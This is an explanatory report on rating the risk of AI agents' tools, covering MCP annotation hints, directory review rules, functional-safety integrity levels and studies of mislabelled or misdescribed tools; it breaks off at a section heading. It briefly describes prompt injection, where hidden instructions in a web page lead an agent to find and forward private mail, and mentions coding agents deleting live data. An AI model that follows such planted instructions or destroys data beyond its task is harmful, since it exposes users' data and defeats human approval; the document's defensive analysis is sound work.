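# Assigning risk levels to AI agents' tools with functional safety integrity methods

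## Agent tools, risk labels and integrity levels: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from the world or act on it, such as by searching files, sending mail, deleting records, paying an invoice or moving a robotic arm. Some of these actions can do harm, so the people who build and run agents assign risk levels to tools and use the levels to decide which actions run automatically and which wait for a person. Most agent software uses a static label, a risk class such as "read-only" or "high risk" that someone assigns to the tool in advance and that stays the same for every use. Engineers who design cars, railways and chemical plants use an older method, in which they start from a particular harmful event, estimate its risk, and derive from that estimate how dependable the protection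 against it must be.

Suppose an AI agent in the customer-service department of a mid-sized company can search files, send e-mail and delete customer records. An employee asks it to clear out duplicate records and let the account managers know. The job might take forty tool calls, and an employee who has to approve all forty may as well do it by hand, so some calls need to run unattended. Ranking the tools is not enough to decide which ones, even if it seems obvious that search is harmless, e-mail needs some care and deletion needs approval, because the risk also depends on how each tool is used. Deleting three duplicates from a test copy does no harm, but a badly written filter could make the same tool empty the live database. E-mail to a colleague is routine, whereas sending the salary file to an outside address is a data breach. Search contributes to that breach because the agent could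 attach the file only after search had found it.

### From the model's request to its effect

The language model inside an agent produces text and cannot delete anything by itself. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered about 140 experts on agent tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* describes the usual arrangement, in which developers embed a general-purpose model in other software that lets it use tools. A *tool call* is one use of a tool, with particular arguments, at a particular moment. The *host* is the program that runs the agent and decides whether a tool call goes ahead. A *server* is a program that offers tools to hosts, either on the same machine or over the internet. Hosts and servers need a common format for their messages. The most widely used is the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard introduced in late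 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are MCP hosts.

The overview from Model Context Protocol (2026) follows a weather query through the protocol, and a record deletion takes the same route:

1. The host asks each connected server for its tools. The server returns a name, a description and a list of expected arguments for each one, sometimes with hints about risk.
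2. The host merges the tools from all servers into one list and gives it to the model.
3. Partway through the task, the model produces a request that names the deletion tool and supplies arguments, such as a filter that picks out duplicates.
4. The host intercepts the request. Nothing has happened to the records yet. **This is the main point at which a host consults a risk level**, and it can run the call, ask the user or refuse.
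5. If the call goes ahead, the host sends it to the server, the server runs the function, and the records disappear.
6. The server returns a result, the host passes it to the model, and the model produces its next request or a final answer.

Risk levels can also be applied at other points. A user or administrator can switch the deletion tool off beforehand, so that the model never has access to it. A company can put a gateway, a program that screens traffic, between the host and a remote server. In the protocol's July 2026 version, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), requests to remote servers carry the tool's name in a header, and a gateway can authorise calls directly from the headers. Such a gateway can read the tool's name but not the filter argument, unless the server's developer has marked that argument to be copied into a header too. The server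 itself can also pause in the middle of a call and ask the user to confirm. In the same announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, gives the example of a query that would delete data.

The protocol leaves the decision at step 4 to the host. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) says that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards marks a recommendation and not a requirement. Many developers do not follow it. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 MCP hosts on GitHub and found that only 37.2% hold a tool call until the user approves it, while 77.2% let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance. One in five has neither control and runs whatever the model requests. A language model did most of the classifying, and a manual check of 30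 hosts put its accuracy at 96.5%, so the percentages are probably close. However, they describe published code, and about a fifth of these hosts are utilities for developers who build or test AI systems. The study also does not weight hosts by how much they are used, and a few popular ones could account for most real use.

Even a host that does stop at step 4 may check too little information. A March 2026 post on risk labels from Model Context Protocol (2026) concludes that the risk of an e-mail search tool depends on which other tools the agent has. If the agent can also read web pages and send messages out, an attacker can hide instructions in a page and have the agent find private mail and forward it. The experts at NIST's workshop ran into the same difficulty when they discussed how to classify tools. NIST notes that a classification by risk "will depend on deployment conditions". The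 *context* of a call is everything other than the tool's name that changes what the call does, including the arguments, the target, the data, the permissions, the software version and the other tools in the session.

### Why the question has grown

It was easier to decide which tools could run unattended when agents mostly looked things up. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a mailbox or the course of a drone. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total usage. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

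Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, measured usage by counting downloads from two large package registries. Downloads show that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent called a particular tool on it. Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server, and download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools, and perception tools about half. The study therefore supports the claim that developers increasingly install servers that can act, but it does not establish that 65% of what agents do is action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into categories, and the sorting looks reasonably sound because 14 human validators agreed with 81% of the labels they checked.

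The kind of action tool matters as much as the number when someone has to rate them. General-purpose tools, which operate a web browser or a whole computer, drove much of the shift. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware. A single label on the browser tool has to cover both. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration, but the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

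### Hazard, risk and integrity level

Safety engineers distinguish between three terms that people often use interchangeably. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade or an agent's power to delete live records. A *hazardous event* is a malfunction or wrong action combined with the situation in which it does harm. For example, deleting the wrong rows is an error that becomes a hazardous event when the database is live and has no backup. *Risk* combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity.

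*Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. This definition comes from IEC (2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to IEC 61508, the general standard in the field. The guide gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power when the windings get hot provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to detect or react to anything. For the customer-service agent, an approval step resembles the sensor. Leaving out the deletion tool removes the hazard by design. The guide treats such design measures as "of primary importance" and functional safety as one method among several.

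Another example in the guide is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The hazard analysis leads to a *safety function*: when the operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the interlock cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, so that the blade stops within one second. The engineers then assess how dependable this function has to be, based on how bad the injury could be (from a bruise to an amputated hand) and how often people lift the cover (from many times a day to less than once a month). In this example, the function needs safety integrity level 2, or SIL 2. The scale runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and higher levels require a lower probability that the function fails dangerously.

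An *integrity level* grades how dependable a safeguard must be. The safeguard in this machine is the whole chain of switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake, so the SIL applies to that chain and not to the blade. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange in automation, reprints the definition from IEC 61508 with a note that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". "A SIL 3 tool" is therefore loose shorthand for "a tool whose safeguard must meet SIL 3". The shorthand is misleading because it makes a requirement on the safeguard sound like a quality the tool already has. Buyers of safeguards can make a related mistake when they see a component labelled "SIL 3". *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, in which the automation company Omron reprints an answer from IEC, explains that such a component can support safety functions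 up to that level, but that this capability is not enough by itself to achieve the level.

For the customer-service agent, the safety function might be that the host holds any call that would delete more than ten live records until a named person approves it. The integrity level would apply to that function and so to everything it depends on, including the host's check, the on-screen message and the person. IEC counts a human operator's critical actions as part of the safety-related system, so if the person clicks "approve" without reading the message, the safeguard has failed.

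ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its scale is the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D, with D for the highest risk, and the level determines which of the standard's requirements apply. Engineers derive it from three estimates:

- *Severity* is how bad the harm from a hazardous event would be.
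- *Exposure* is how often the system is in a situation where the wrong action would do harm, which is a different matter from how often the system errs.
- *Controllability* is how likely the people involved are to avert the harm once the wrong action has begun, and these need not be the people in charge of the system, since, as the consultancy Kugler Maag notes, a pedestrian may be able to jump out of a car's way.

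These standards were not written for AI agents, and they suit some agents better than others. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. IEC 61508 is much broader, and IEC's examples include the remote operation of a network-connected process plant, so the standard suits an agent that controls machinery fairly well. It suits an agent that handles records less well, because IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health, and emptying a customer database may injure nobody. The guide does allow developers to apply the standard to other systems with critical functions, such as the protection of equipment or products, which leaves room to use the method for risks to data and money. Deliberate interference is harder to accommodate because, according to the guide, IEC 61508 does not cover the precautions that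 may be needed against unauthorised people who undermine a safety function. Such people could interfere with an agent through the emails and web pages it reads.

### Two meanings of "tool"

The "software tools" that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 classify are programs that engineers use during development, such as compilers, code generators and test programs, not tools that an AI agent calls. ISO's added guidance in the 2018 edition also concerns these development programs. A faulty compiler could put an error into a brake controller's software, and a faulty test program could miss one. IEC 61508 sorts the programs into classes T1, T2 and T3 by how a fault in them could affect the finished software. ISO 26262 assigns a "tool confidence level" based on whether a malfunction could introduce or overlook an error and how likely the developers are to catch it. The result determines how much evidence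 a development team needs before it relies on the program.

An agent's tools act while the agent is running, and the person who rates them wants to know what harm a call could do. A compiler that a coding agent calls could need two ratings, one for the errors it might put into a product and one for the harm the agent could do with it. Neither rating can be inferred from the other.

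## Static risk labels: what they say and who assigns them

MCP's *annotations* are the static labels that most directly determine whether a tool call runs unattended. They are a handful of yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to each tool it offers. Other schemes rate tools as low, medium or high, or on a five-level scale, and some organisations rate a whole agent instead of its separate tools. The schemes count different things as risky, so a tool can look harmless under one and serious under another. They also differ in who assigns the labels, and some of those people benefit when a label is low.

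### The four MCP hints

The hints entered the protocol in March 2025. A July 2026 Model Context Protocol charter for the group that reviews them lists the same four, along with six open proposals for changes. Each hint has a default, which a host should assume when the server's author has left the hint out.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
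| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something and not only add to it | true | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

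The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A tool with no hints is assumed to change things, possibly destroy data, be unsafe to repeat and interact with the outside world. An author who wants hosts to treat the tool more leniently has to use the hints to claim that it is less risky.

"Destructive" has a narrow meaning here. According to Deno's *Annotations*, a reference page for Google's registry of agents, setting the hint to false means the tool makes only additive changes, and the hint has no meaning for a read-only tool. An additive change can still be irreversible. Sending an e-mail adds a message to somebody's inbox and deletes nothing, so an author can truthfully mark an e-mail tool as non-destructive even though nobody can take the message back.

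The idempotent hint matters most when a connection drops. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice and receives no confirmation. If the host repeats the request and the first payment went through, the company pays twice. The hint indicates whether the tool's author considers a retry safe, but the host can't learn from any of the hints how to check whether the first call took effect or how to reverse it.

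openWorldHint leaves the most room for interpretation, because "outside" can mean beyond the machine or beyond the company network. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* marks every one of the sales-software company's tools as open-world, on the ground that they all reach Outreach's own backend. The sample code from Nuxt, a web framework, marks tools that create, update and delete records as closed-world. A host that restricts open-world tools would therefore treat two very similar record tools differently.

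In practice, hosts act mainly on readOnlyHint. Vaughan (2026), *The Writes Mode*, describes an approval mode called "writes" in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In this mode, Codex runs tools marked read-only without a prompt, treats tools with no hints as writes, and always asks for approval of tools marked destructive, even if they are also marked read-only. It asks again for each write. Since ordinary writes need approval anyway, the destructive hint changes the outcome only for a tool marked both destructive and read-only. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT treats any tool without readOnlyHint as a write and by default asks the user to confirm writes. In both hosts, a mistaken readOnlyHint can remove the prompt altogether, whereas a mistaken destructiveHint on a tool that writes changes little.

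All of this assumes that the host can rely on the hint. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for programmers, warns that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. A server could mark a tool read-only even though it deletes the user's files. When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, reviewed the original proposal, he wondered how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore such hints entirely. The maintainers settled on a compromise in which hosts treat hints as untrusted by default and decide how much weight to give them.

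Spahr-Summers's objection applies most strongly to hints that lower a tool's apparent risk. If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, a host that accepts the hint loses only the time one prompt takes. A bigger problem is that each host decides which servers to trust. Model Context Protocol reports that most hosts treat a server as trusted once somebody installs it, so the rule about untrusted servers rarely applies in those hosts.

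### Ratings with several levels

A yes-or-no hint cannot show that one write is worse than another. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends that the team building an agent rate each tool as low, medium or high risk. The team considers whether the tool only reads or also writes, whether the action is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The host then responds automatically to the rating, for example by running an extra check before a high-risk function or passing the decision to a person.

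OpenAI gives no thresholds and does not explain how to combine the four factors, so two teams could follow the guide and still rate the same tool differently. Its examples of actions that need human oversight are cancelling orders, making payments and authorising *large* refunds. The size of a refund is an argument of the call, so a single rating for the refund tool cannot distinguish a $5 refund from a $5,000 one. OpenAI recommends human oversight only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". A team that follows this advice will reduce oversight as it comes to trust the agent, although the tool can still do as much harm as before.

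Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, use five levels with more explicit definitions:

1. **Safe:** the tool only reads, with no side effects and no access to sensitive data.
2. **Low:** it takes minor, reversible actions or reads personal data that is not sensitive.
3. **Medium:** it reads sensitive data or makes lasting changes.
4. **High:** it takes irreversible actions, affects security controls or has system-level permissions.
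5. **Critical:** it could cause large-scale harm, intrusion into systems or severe loss of privacy.

Unlike the MCP hints, this rubric includes data sensitivity, so a read-only tool can reach level 3. The level applies to the tool in general. Li and colleagues deliberately exclude particular calls and the environment the tool runs in.

Some institutions rate the whole AI system. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* has three tiers. The low tier covers systems that search, retrieve or summarise low-risk data for internal use. The moderate tier covers systems that analyse internal business data and may call tools within defined workflows. The high tier covers systems that affect administrative, high-risk or health data through tool calls, act with some autonomy across the university's main record systems, or can take actions that are hard to reverse. Owners must classify a system before deployment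 and update its tier as its capabilities change. A low-risk system needs little more than a completed checklist and users who know the basic precautions. A high-risk system needs human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch.

Stanford's tiers overlap because a system belongs to a tier if it meets *any* of the listed conditions. A chatbot that only retrieves health records fits the low tier because it is read-only and the high tier because it handles health data. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) resolves such conflicts by using the agent's highest score. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including action authority, reversibility and data sensitivity, and a single 3 puts the whole agent in the top tier. The framework also averages the scores, but the average never changes the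 tier, because it can rise above 1 only if some score is 2 or 3, and that score already determines the tier.

The strict rule stops eleven mild scores from hiding one serious danger. It also puts many agents in the top tier, because either long-term memory or access to a third-party system is enough to qualify. A tier for the whole system can help a university or company decide which projects to review. It does not help much with the customer-service agent's forty calls, which all have the same tier because they come from the same system. Stanford partly fills this gap with a separate list of actions, including external communications, spending, deletions and permission changes, that need human approval in any system.

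### Five tools with labels

The table gives one defensible set of labels for the customer-service agent's three tools and two others it might have. The last two columns apply OpenAI's factors and the rubric from Li and colleagues.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world | Low, medium or high | Level 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search company files | yes | does not apply | yes | no | low | 3 |
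| Add a note to a record | no | no | no | no | low | 2 |
| Update a customer's details | no | yes | yes | no | medium | 3 |
| Delete customer records | no | yes | yes | no | high | 4 |
| Send e-mail | no | no | no | yes | high | 4 |

The schemes differ most on the search tool. It changes nothing, so Codex and ChatGPT would run it without asking, but it reaches level 3 of the rubric because it can open the salary file. E-mail gets the same level as deletion because neither can be undone, although only deletion is destructive in MCP's sense.

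Nuxt's sample code marks updates as non-destructive, which is disputable because a tool that replaces an old phone number with a new one does more than add data. The "yes" for repeating a deletion depends on the arguments. If the agent deletes records 17 and 42, a second identical call deletes nothing more. If it deletes "the hundred oldest records", each repeated call deletes another hundred.

### Who assigns the labels

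**The server's author** writes the MCP hints and knows best what the code does, such as whether a deletion tool erases records or moves them to a recycle bin. But the author cannot know whether a customer will connect the tool to a live database or a test copy, how sensitive the data will be, or which other tools the agent will have. Authors also benefit from a low-risk label, because a tool labeled read-only interrupts users less. Anthropic ranks the entries in its directory by usage, so fewer interruptions may also help a tool rank higher. Whether authors understate risk for this reason is an open question. Trofimov and Novikov, who collected tens of thousands of labels, decline to infer intent from them.

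**Directory operators** check the hints that a tool's author assigns. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory of tools that users can connect to their products, and both have detailed rules about hints. Anthropic requires every tool to have a title and the applicable hint, which is readOnlyHint for tools that only read and destructiveHint for tools that modify or delete data. These hints set the permissions in Claude, where read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call and destructive tools always prompt the user.

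Anthropic also rejects any tool that mixes reading and writing. A developer may not submit a catch-all "API request" tool whose arguments determine whether it fetches or deletes, even if the description documents the difference. The developer has to split it into separate tools, ideally one each for creating, updating and deleting. This rule improves static labels more than any change in the vocabulary, because no single label could fit the catch-all tool.

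OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation allows the read-only label only if a tool has no side effects and is safe to retry. A tool that sends data out, for example by posting a message or uploading a file, must count as a write so that the host can ask for confirmation. Developers must justify in detail their choices for readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint. OpenAI names wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection, and Anthropic attributes 30% of its rejections to missing labels.

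Some tools are still hard to label under these rules. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a developer whose app OpenAI had rejected twice asked how to label a tool that produces a checkout link. Another participant recommended "read-only", reasoning that the tool creates and changes no data. That label is right if the tool looks up an existing link. But if the tool opens a new order with a payment provider, it creates something outside the conversation, which is a write under OpenAI's rule. In a second thread, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection for hints that did not appear to match the tool's behaviour, so OpenAI's reviewers had evidently compared the two.

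The depth of a directory's review varies. By default, Anthropic scans a new server automatically and lists it as a "Community" connector. Only some servers go on to "Verified" review, in which people run a functional test of each tool, and Anthropic cautions that even this "isn't a security audit". A read-only hint in the directory can therefore rest on the author's word and an automatic scan. Reviewers test tools using an account with sample data, so they don't see what a tool can reach in a real company. A directory's owner has a reason to be lenient, because it wants a large catalogue of tools that run smoothly, but its reputation could suffer if a listed tool does damage. Both companies exclude the riskiest category, tools that transfer money, from their directories instead of relying on labels. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions only with written permission.

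**The host's maker** decides what each label does. Its software has access to the exact arguments of a call and the other tools in the session, which the server's author never sees. It cannot detect what the server will do with the request. A host can use this extra information to go beyond the label. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks for confirmation based on the app's permissions and the context of the action. The maker benefits from low-risk labels because its product then interrupts people less. Host makers are often server authors too. The group that reviews MCP's annotations includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Anthropic, all of which build both hosts and servers.

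**The deploying organisation** knows things that nobody upstream can know, such as which database is live, which files hold salaries and what permissions the agent's account has. But it rarely knows the server's code, which a supplier can change after the review. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* therefore recommends a registry that gives each tool a fixed version, a classification of the data it touches and a review expiry date. Fixing the version is easier for a package on the company's own machines than for a service somebody else runs.

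A registry helps only if something enforces it. AWS lists a common fault in which the registry exists as a document, but agents keep finding and calling tools that nobody has reviewed. On its five-stage maturity scale, organisations at the first stage leave authorisation to the model's reasoning, and those at the fourth run a gateway that refuses any call no policy permits. AWS sells the gateway it describes, but the reasoning applies to any product that does the same job. Within an organisation, paperwork creates an incentive to rate risk low. For example, a Stanford department that classifies its agent as low risk fills in a checklist and avoids the annual review, the data risk assessment and the kill-switch test.

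**The user** knows what the task is for and which records matter, but has usually never seen the tool's code. As of March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol, no host displayed the annotations in its approval prompts or let people filter tools by them. The closest feature was a read-only mode from GitHub, the code-hosting service, which about 17% of its users had switched on. Users benefit from a lenient label immediately because the interruptions stop. Vaughan notes that in another Codex mode, "auto", approving a tool once can suppress later prompts for it in the same session. That approval then works as a static label, since it covers later calls whatever their arguments.

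**A language model** can rate thousands of tools at little cost. Li and colleagues needed risk levels for 6,108 tools from two research collections, UltraTool and Seal-Tools, for a system that steers agents towards less risky tools. They gave each tool's name and description to three AI systems, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen, and asked each for a single number from 1 to 5 based on the scope of the impact, its reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. They used the median when the three ratings differed by no more than one, and reviewed the other 777 tools (about 13%) themselves.

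The three systems agreed well on the Seal-Tools collection but poorly on UltraTool. They gave identical ratings to 84.4% of tools in Seal-Tools, where the descriptions follow a fairly standard format, and to 45.7% in UltraTool, where the descriptions are vaguer and more varied. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.856 for Seal-Tools and 0.523 for UltraTool.

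Li and colleagues also had a human expert rate 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing the labels. The expert chose the same level for 60.0% of them and came within one level for 77.3%. However, nearly 62% of the 6,108 tools were labelled level 1, so rating every tool level 1 would match the labels about as often as the expert did. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more heavily, was only 0.362 out of a possible 1.

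Most of the large disagreements concerned tools with access to personal, financial or health data whose descriptions gave few details, and the expert rated these higher than the models did. Because the study had only one human rater, it cannot separate the models' errors from that person's strictness. It suggests that agreement among models is weak evidence that a label is right, since all three read the same brief descriptions. The server's author usually writes the description and, unlike the models, may have a commercial interest in a low label. An inaccurate description can lead to an inaccurate rating.

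The researchers then used the labels to limit which tools an agent is offered. An ordinary search of UltraTool returned lists of five tools, and 17.6% of the tools listed were at level 3 or above. The full system, with a filter that normally allows one such tool per list, cut this to 7.3%. The filter also removed tools that people needed, because a deletion tool has the same label whether or not the user has asked for a deletion. When a task called for a tool at level 3 or above, the list contained a suitable one 39.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the system ranked by relevance alone.

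### How many tools have labels

Trofimov and Novikov made the largest count of tool hints. On 27 July 2026 they took a snapshot of the official MCP registry and queried all 9,234 servers that offered a remote connection. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and 74.0% of the tools had at least one hint. Most of the tools with hints come from one publisher, Pipeworx, which accounts for 45.0% of all the tools and sets all four hints on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% have no hints.

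Tool authors set destructiveHint on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on read-only ones, where it has no meaning. It applies to only 12.9% of tools, and only 3.1% are marked as destructive. Where the hint applies, authors override the cautious default about three times out of four, declaring that the tool destroys nothing. Many of those declarations may be true, but Trofimov and Novikov recorded the hints without calling any tools, so the census cannot show how many are.

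Their census left out servers that run only on the user's own machine. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of these at random from npm, a large public package registry, and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. In the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, mostly reference and popular ones, 41.5% of tools had no hints. Studies that sample well-known servers will therefore overstate how common labels are across the registry, though their figures may be closer to what a typical user encounters, because popular servers get more use. Neither Afsar nor Trofimov and Novikov weighted tools by use.

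Afsar also found that servers label either all of their tools or none. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had no hints. This suggests that the developers of unlabelled servers never adopted annotations, because developers who found some tools hard to label would have left gaps. Developers who do use hints generally distinguish between tools. In the remote census, 76.7% of the servers with several tools and at least one hint gave different combinations of hints to different tools. The shares of unlabelled tools in the two studies, 47.2% and 58.8%, describe different kinds of server, so averaging them would be a mistake. The type that Afsar could test makes up 30.7% of the registry, and that share is falling.

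### The case for static labels

Static labels take little effort because an author sets the hints once, in a few lines of code. Rating each call separately requires a new judgement every time. For a tool that looks up the weather, that judgement would almost always be the same, so a fixed label is good enough.

Static risk labels also make the host's behaviour predictable. A user learns which tools will cause an interruption, and a developer can test the behaviour in advance. If the host stores the labels and enforces them outside the model, a malicious e-mail that the agent reads during a task cannot change the deletion tool's label. This protection is missing when the model judges the risk itself, because text that misleads the model about the task can also mislead it about the risk.

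People can inspect static labels without running the tools. Trofimov and Novikov read the hints on 98,291 tools without calling any of them, and a company can do the same with the few dozen tools its agents use. It can compare each hint with the tool's description, ask the supplier for a justification, as OpenAI does, and record who approved what. If the deletion tool is labelled read-only, someone can correct the label once, and the correction applies to every later call.

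The cautious defaults are the strongest argument because they make the host ask the user when a tool's risk is unknown, but they also depend most on the host. Around half of tools are unlabelled, so a host that follows the defaults strictly will ask before many harmless searches, and Model Context Protocol acknowledges that hosts vary in how strictly they follow them. It also reports that companies using the protocol want more annotations than exist today, while developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, which confine the agent to an environment where it can do little damage. Model Context Protocol advises using hints to inform decisions and, for guarantees, relying on controls that work even when a hint is false, such as network restrictions or a sandbox. The label on the customer-service agent's deletion tool can bring up a prompt, but a company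 that needs to be certain the agent cannot empty the live database should give it an account without permission to delete there.

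## How static labels go wrong: documented cases

A *misclassification* is a label or level that does not match the harm a tool can do where an agent uses it. Some labels are wrong from the start because the code does something the tool's author did not declare. Others are accurate at first but become wrong after a change in the software version, the other tools in the session, the target or the agent's permissions. The best-known accidents, in which coding agents deleted live data, had more to do with permissions than with labels.

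### Descriptions that do not match the code

Anyone who rates a tool without reading its code has to rely on its description. For *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. The researchers found that 1,907 of the other 17,030 had descriptions that did not match their code, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of those with a description. They found at least one tool with a mismatched description on 35% of the servers.

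A tool is consistent, in their definition, if it meets two conditions. The functions that the description promises must be the functions in the code, and every effect the code has on its surroundings must be among the effects that the description discloses. In symbols, with Φ for functions and Ψ for effects, a tool is inconsistent if Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed). The researchers divide the failures into seven types and illustrate them with variations on a file-search tool:

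| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | First indexes the whole disk |
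| Undeclared change of state | Search local files by name | Also opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Undeclared data flow | Search local files by name | Also uploads the query to an outside server |

The 9.93% includes many tools that aren't dangerous. Overclaiming is the most common type, at 35.4% of cases, and a tool that does less than its description says will usually only waste the agent's time. The three types of undeclared effect make up 24.8% of cases, or roughly 470 tools. Counting only those would still miss some dangerous tools, because some overclaimed features are safeguards. One real tool's description says the user must approve each order before it goes to a trading exchange, but the code submits the order directly. Another is described as running queries "safely" on a salaries database, but it runs any command it receives and saves the changes. Somebody who rated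 these tools from their descriptions would probably give them a lower risk level because of safeguards that don't exist.

Other cases concern privacy. One tool is supposed to convert PDF files on the user's own machine but uploads them to an outside service. Another should only repeat a message but adds a secret key to its reply.

Shi and colleagues built a program that checks tools' descriptions against their code. It finds each tool in the source code and follows it through up to three levels of helper functions, noting sensitive operations such as network requests. It then gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two separate prompts, one to check whether they are consistent and the other to check whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even if only about the type of fault, the program uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons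 and decide.

The opposed prompts matter because the wording of the question strongly affected the answer. When asked about consistency, the model found only 47.2% of the real inconsistencies in a hand-checked sample. It found all of them when asked about inconsistency, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. With both prompts and the deciding step, 96.0% of the reported inconsistencies were real, and the program found 97.5% of the real ones in the sample.

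That last figure is too high for the full collection. The program had passed half of the 400 tools in the sample as consistent and reported the other half, whereas in the full collection it passed about eight tools for each one it reported. Of the 200 tools in the sample that it had passed, five (2.5%) were inconsistent. If the same rate holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and found about 83% of the total, and the true share among tools with descriptions is nearer 13% than 11%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors. The cases are also concentrated on a few servers, with 183 servers accounting for 60.3% of them. Since the study does not weight servers by use, an ordinary user could meet far more or far fewer of these tools than the average suggests.

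The study tested descriptions, not annotations, so it does not measure how many MCP hints are false. Its results are still relevant to any label derived from a description. Li and colleagues' three models, for example, rated tools from names and descriptions alone. Comparing a supplier's hints with its descriptions has a similar problem, since the same author writes both and can make the same mistake in each. An ordinary security scan would also have missed most of these faults. Of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-checked sample, Agent Scan, a scanner made for agents, raised a serious alert on 50, and Semgrep, a general code scanner, flagged five.

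### Hints and names that do not match the code

Trofimov and Novikov counted how many tools have hints but didn't check whether the hints are true. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, came closer to checking this by comparing hints with code. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and used a program to flag tools that might be destructive. Two language models then read the code of 366 flagged tools, with a third model to settle disagreements, and judged 269 destructive.

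The researchers calculated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a hint marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairings of a destructive tool with a host, the call would still run without approval. Because every host behaves the same way in this calculation, the figure is in effect the share of destructive tools that have such a hint and no confirmation step of their own. It rose to at least 10.6% when the researchers added destructive tools that their program had failed to flag.

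Some of those hints are probably correct. Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if it can cause a permanent loss of data, message people, make payments or run any command it receives. MCP's hint is narrower and does not cover tools that only send messages. The models also classified tools somewhat strictly. Two people checked a sample and felt sure about 56 tools. They disagreed with the models on five of these, and in all five they considered the action reversible or harmless. The 5.4% is therefore best read as an estimate of how often a hint would remove a prompt that a cautious user might want. An unknown share of those hints are false.

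A tool's name can mislead just as a hint can. *CVE-2026-48774*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in a tool called `run_sql_readonly`. The tool had a check meant to reject anything but reads, but a request could get past it and change the database. In a live test, the tool reported an ordinary successful read although it had also renamed a table. Version 3.0.9 contains a fix.

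Here the label matched what the developers intended, but the safeguard behind it failed. A host that trusted the name would still have skipped the prompt. The permissions of the tool's database account limited the damage the flaw could do, so a company that had given the tool an account without write access would have lost nothing.

### The same call under another version

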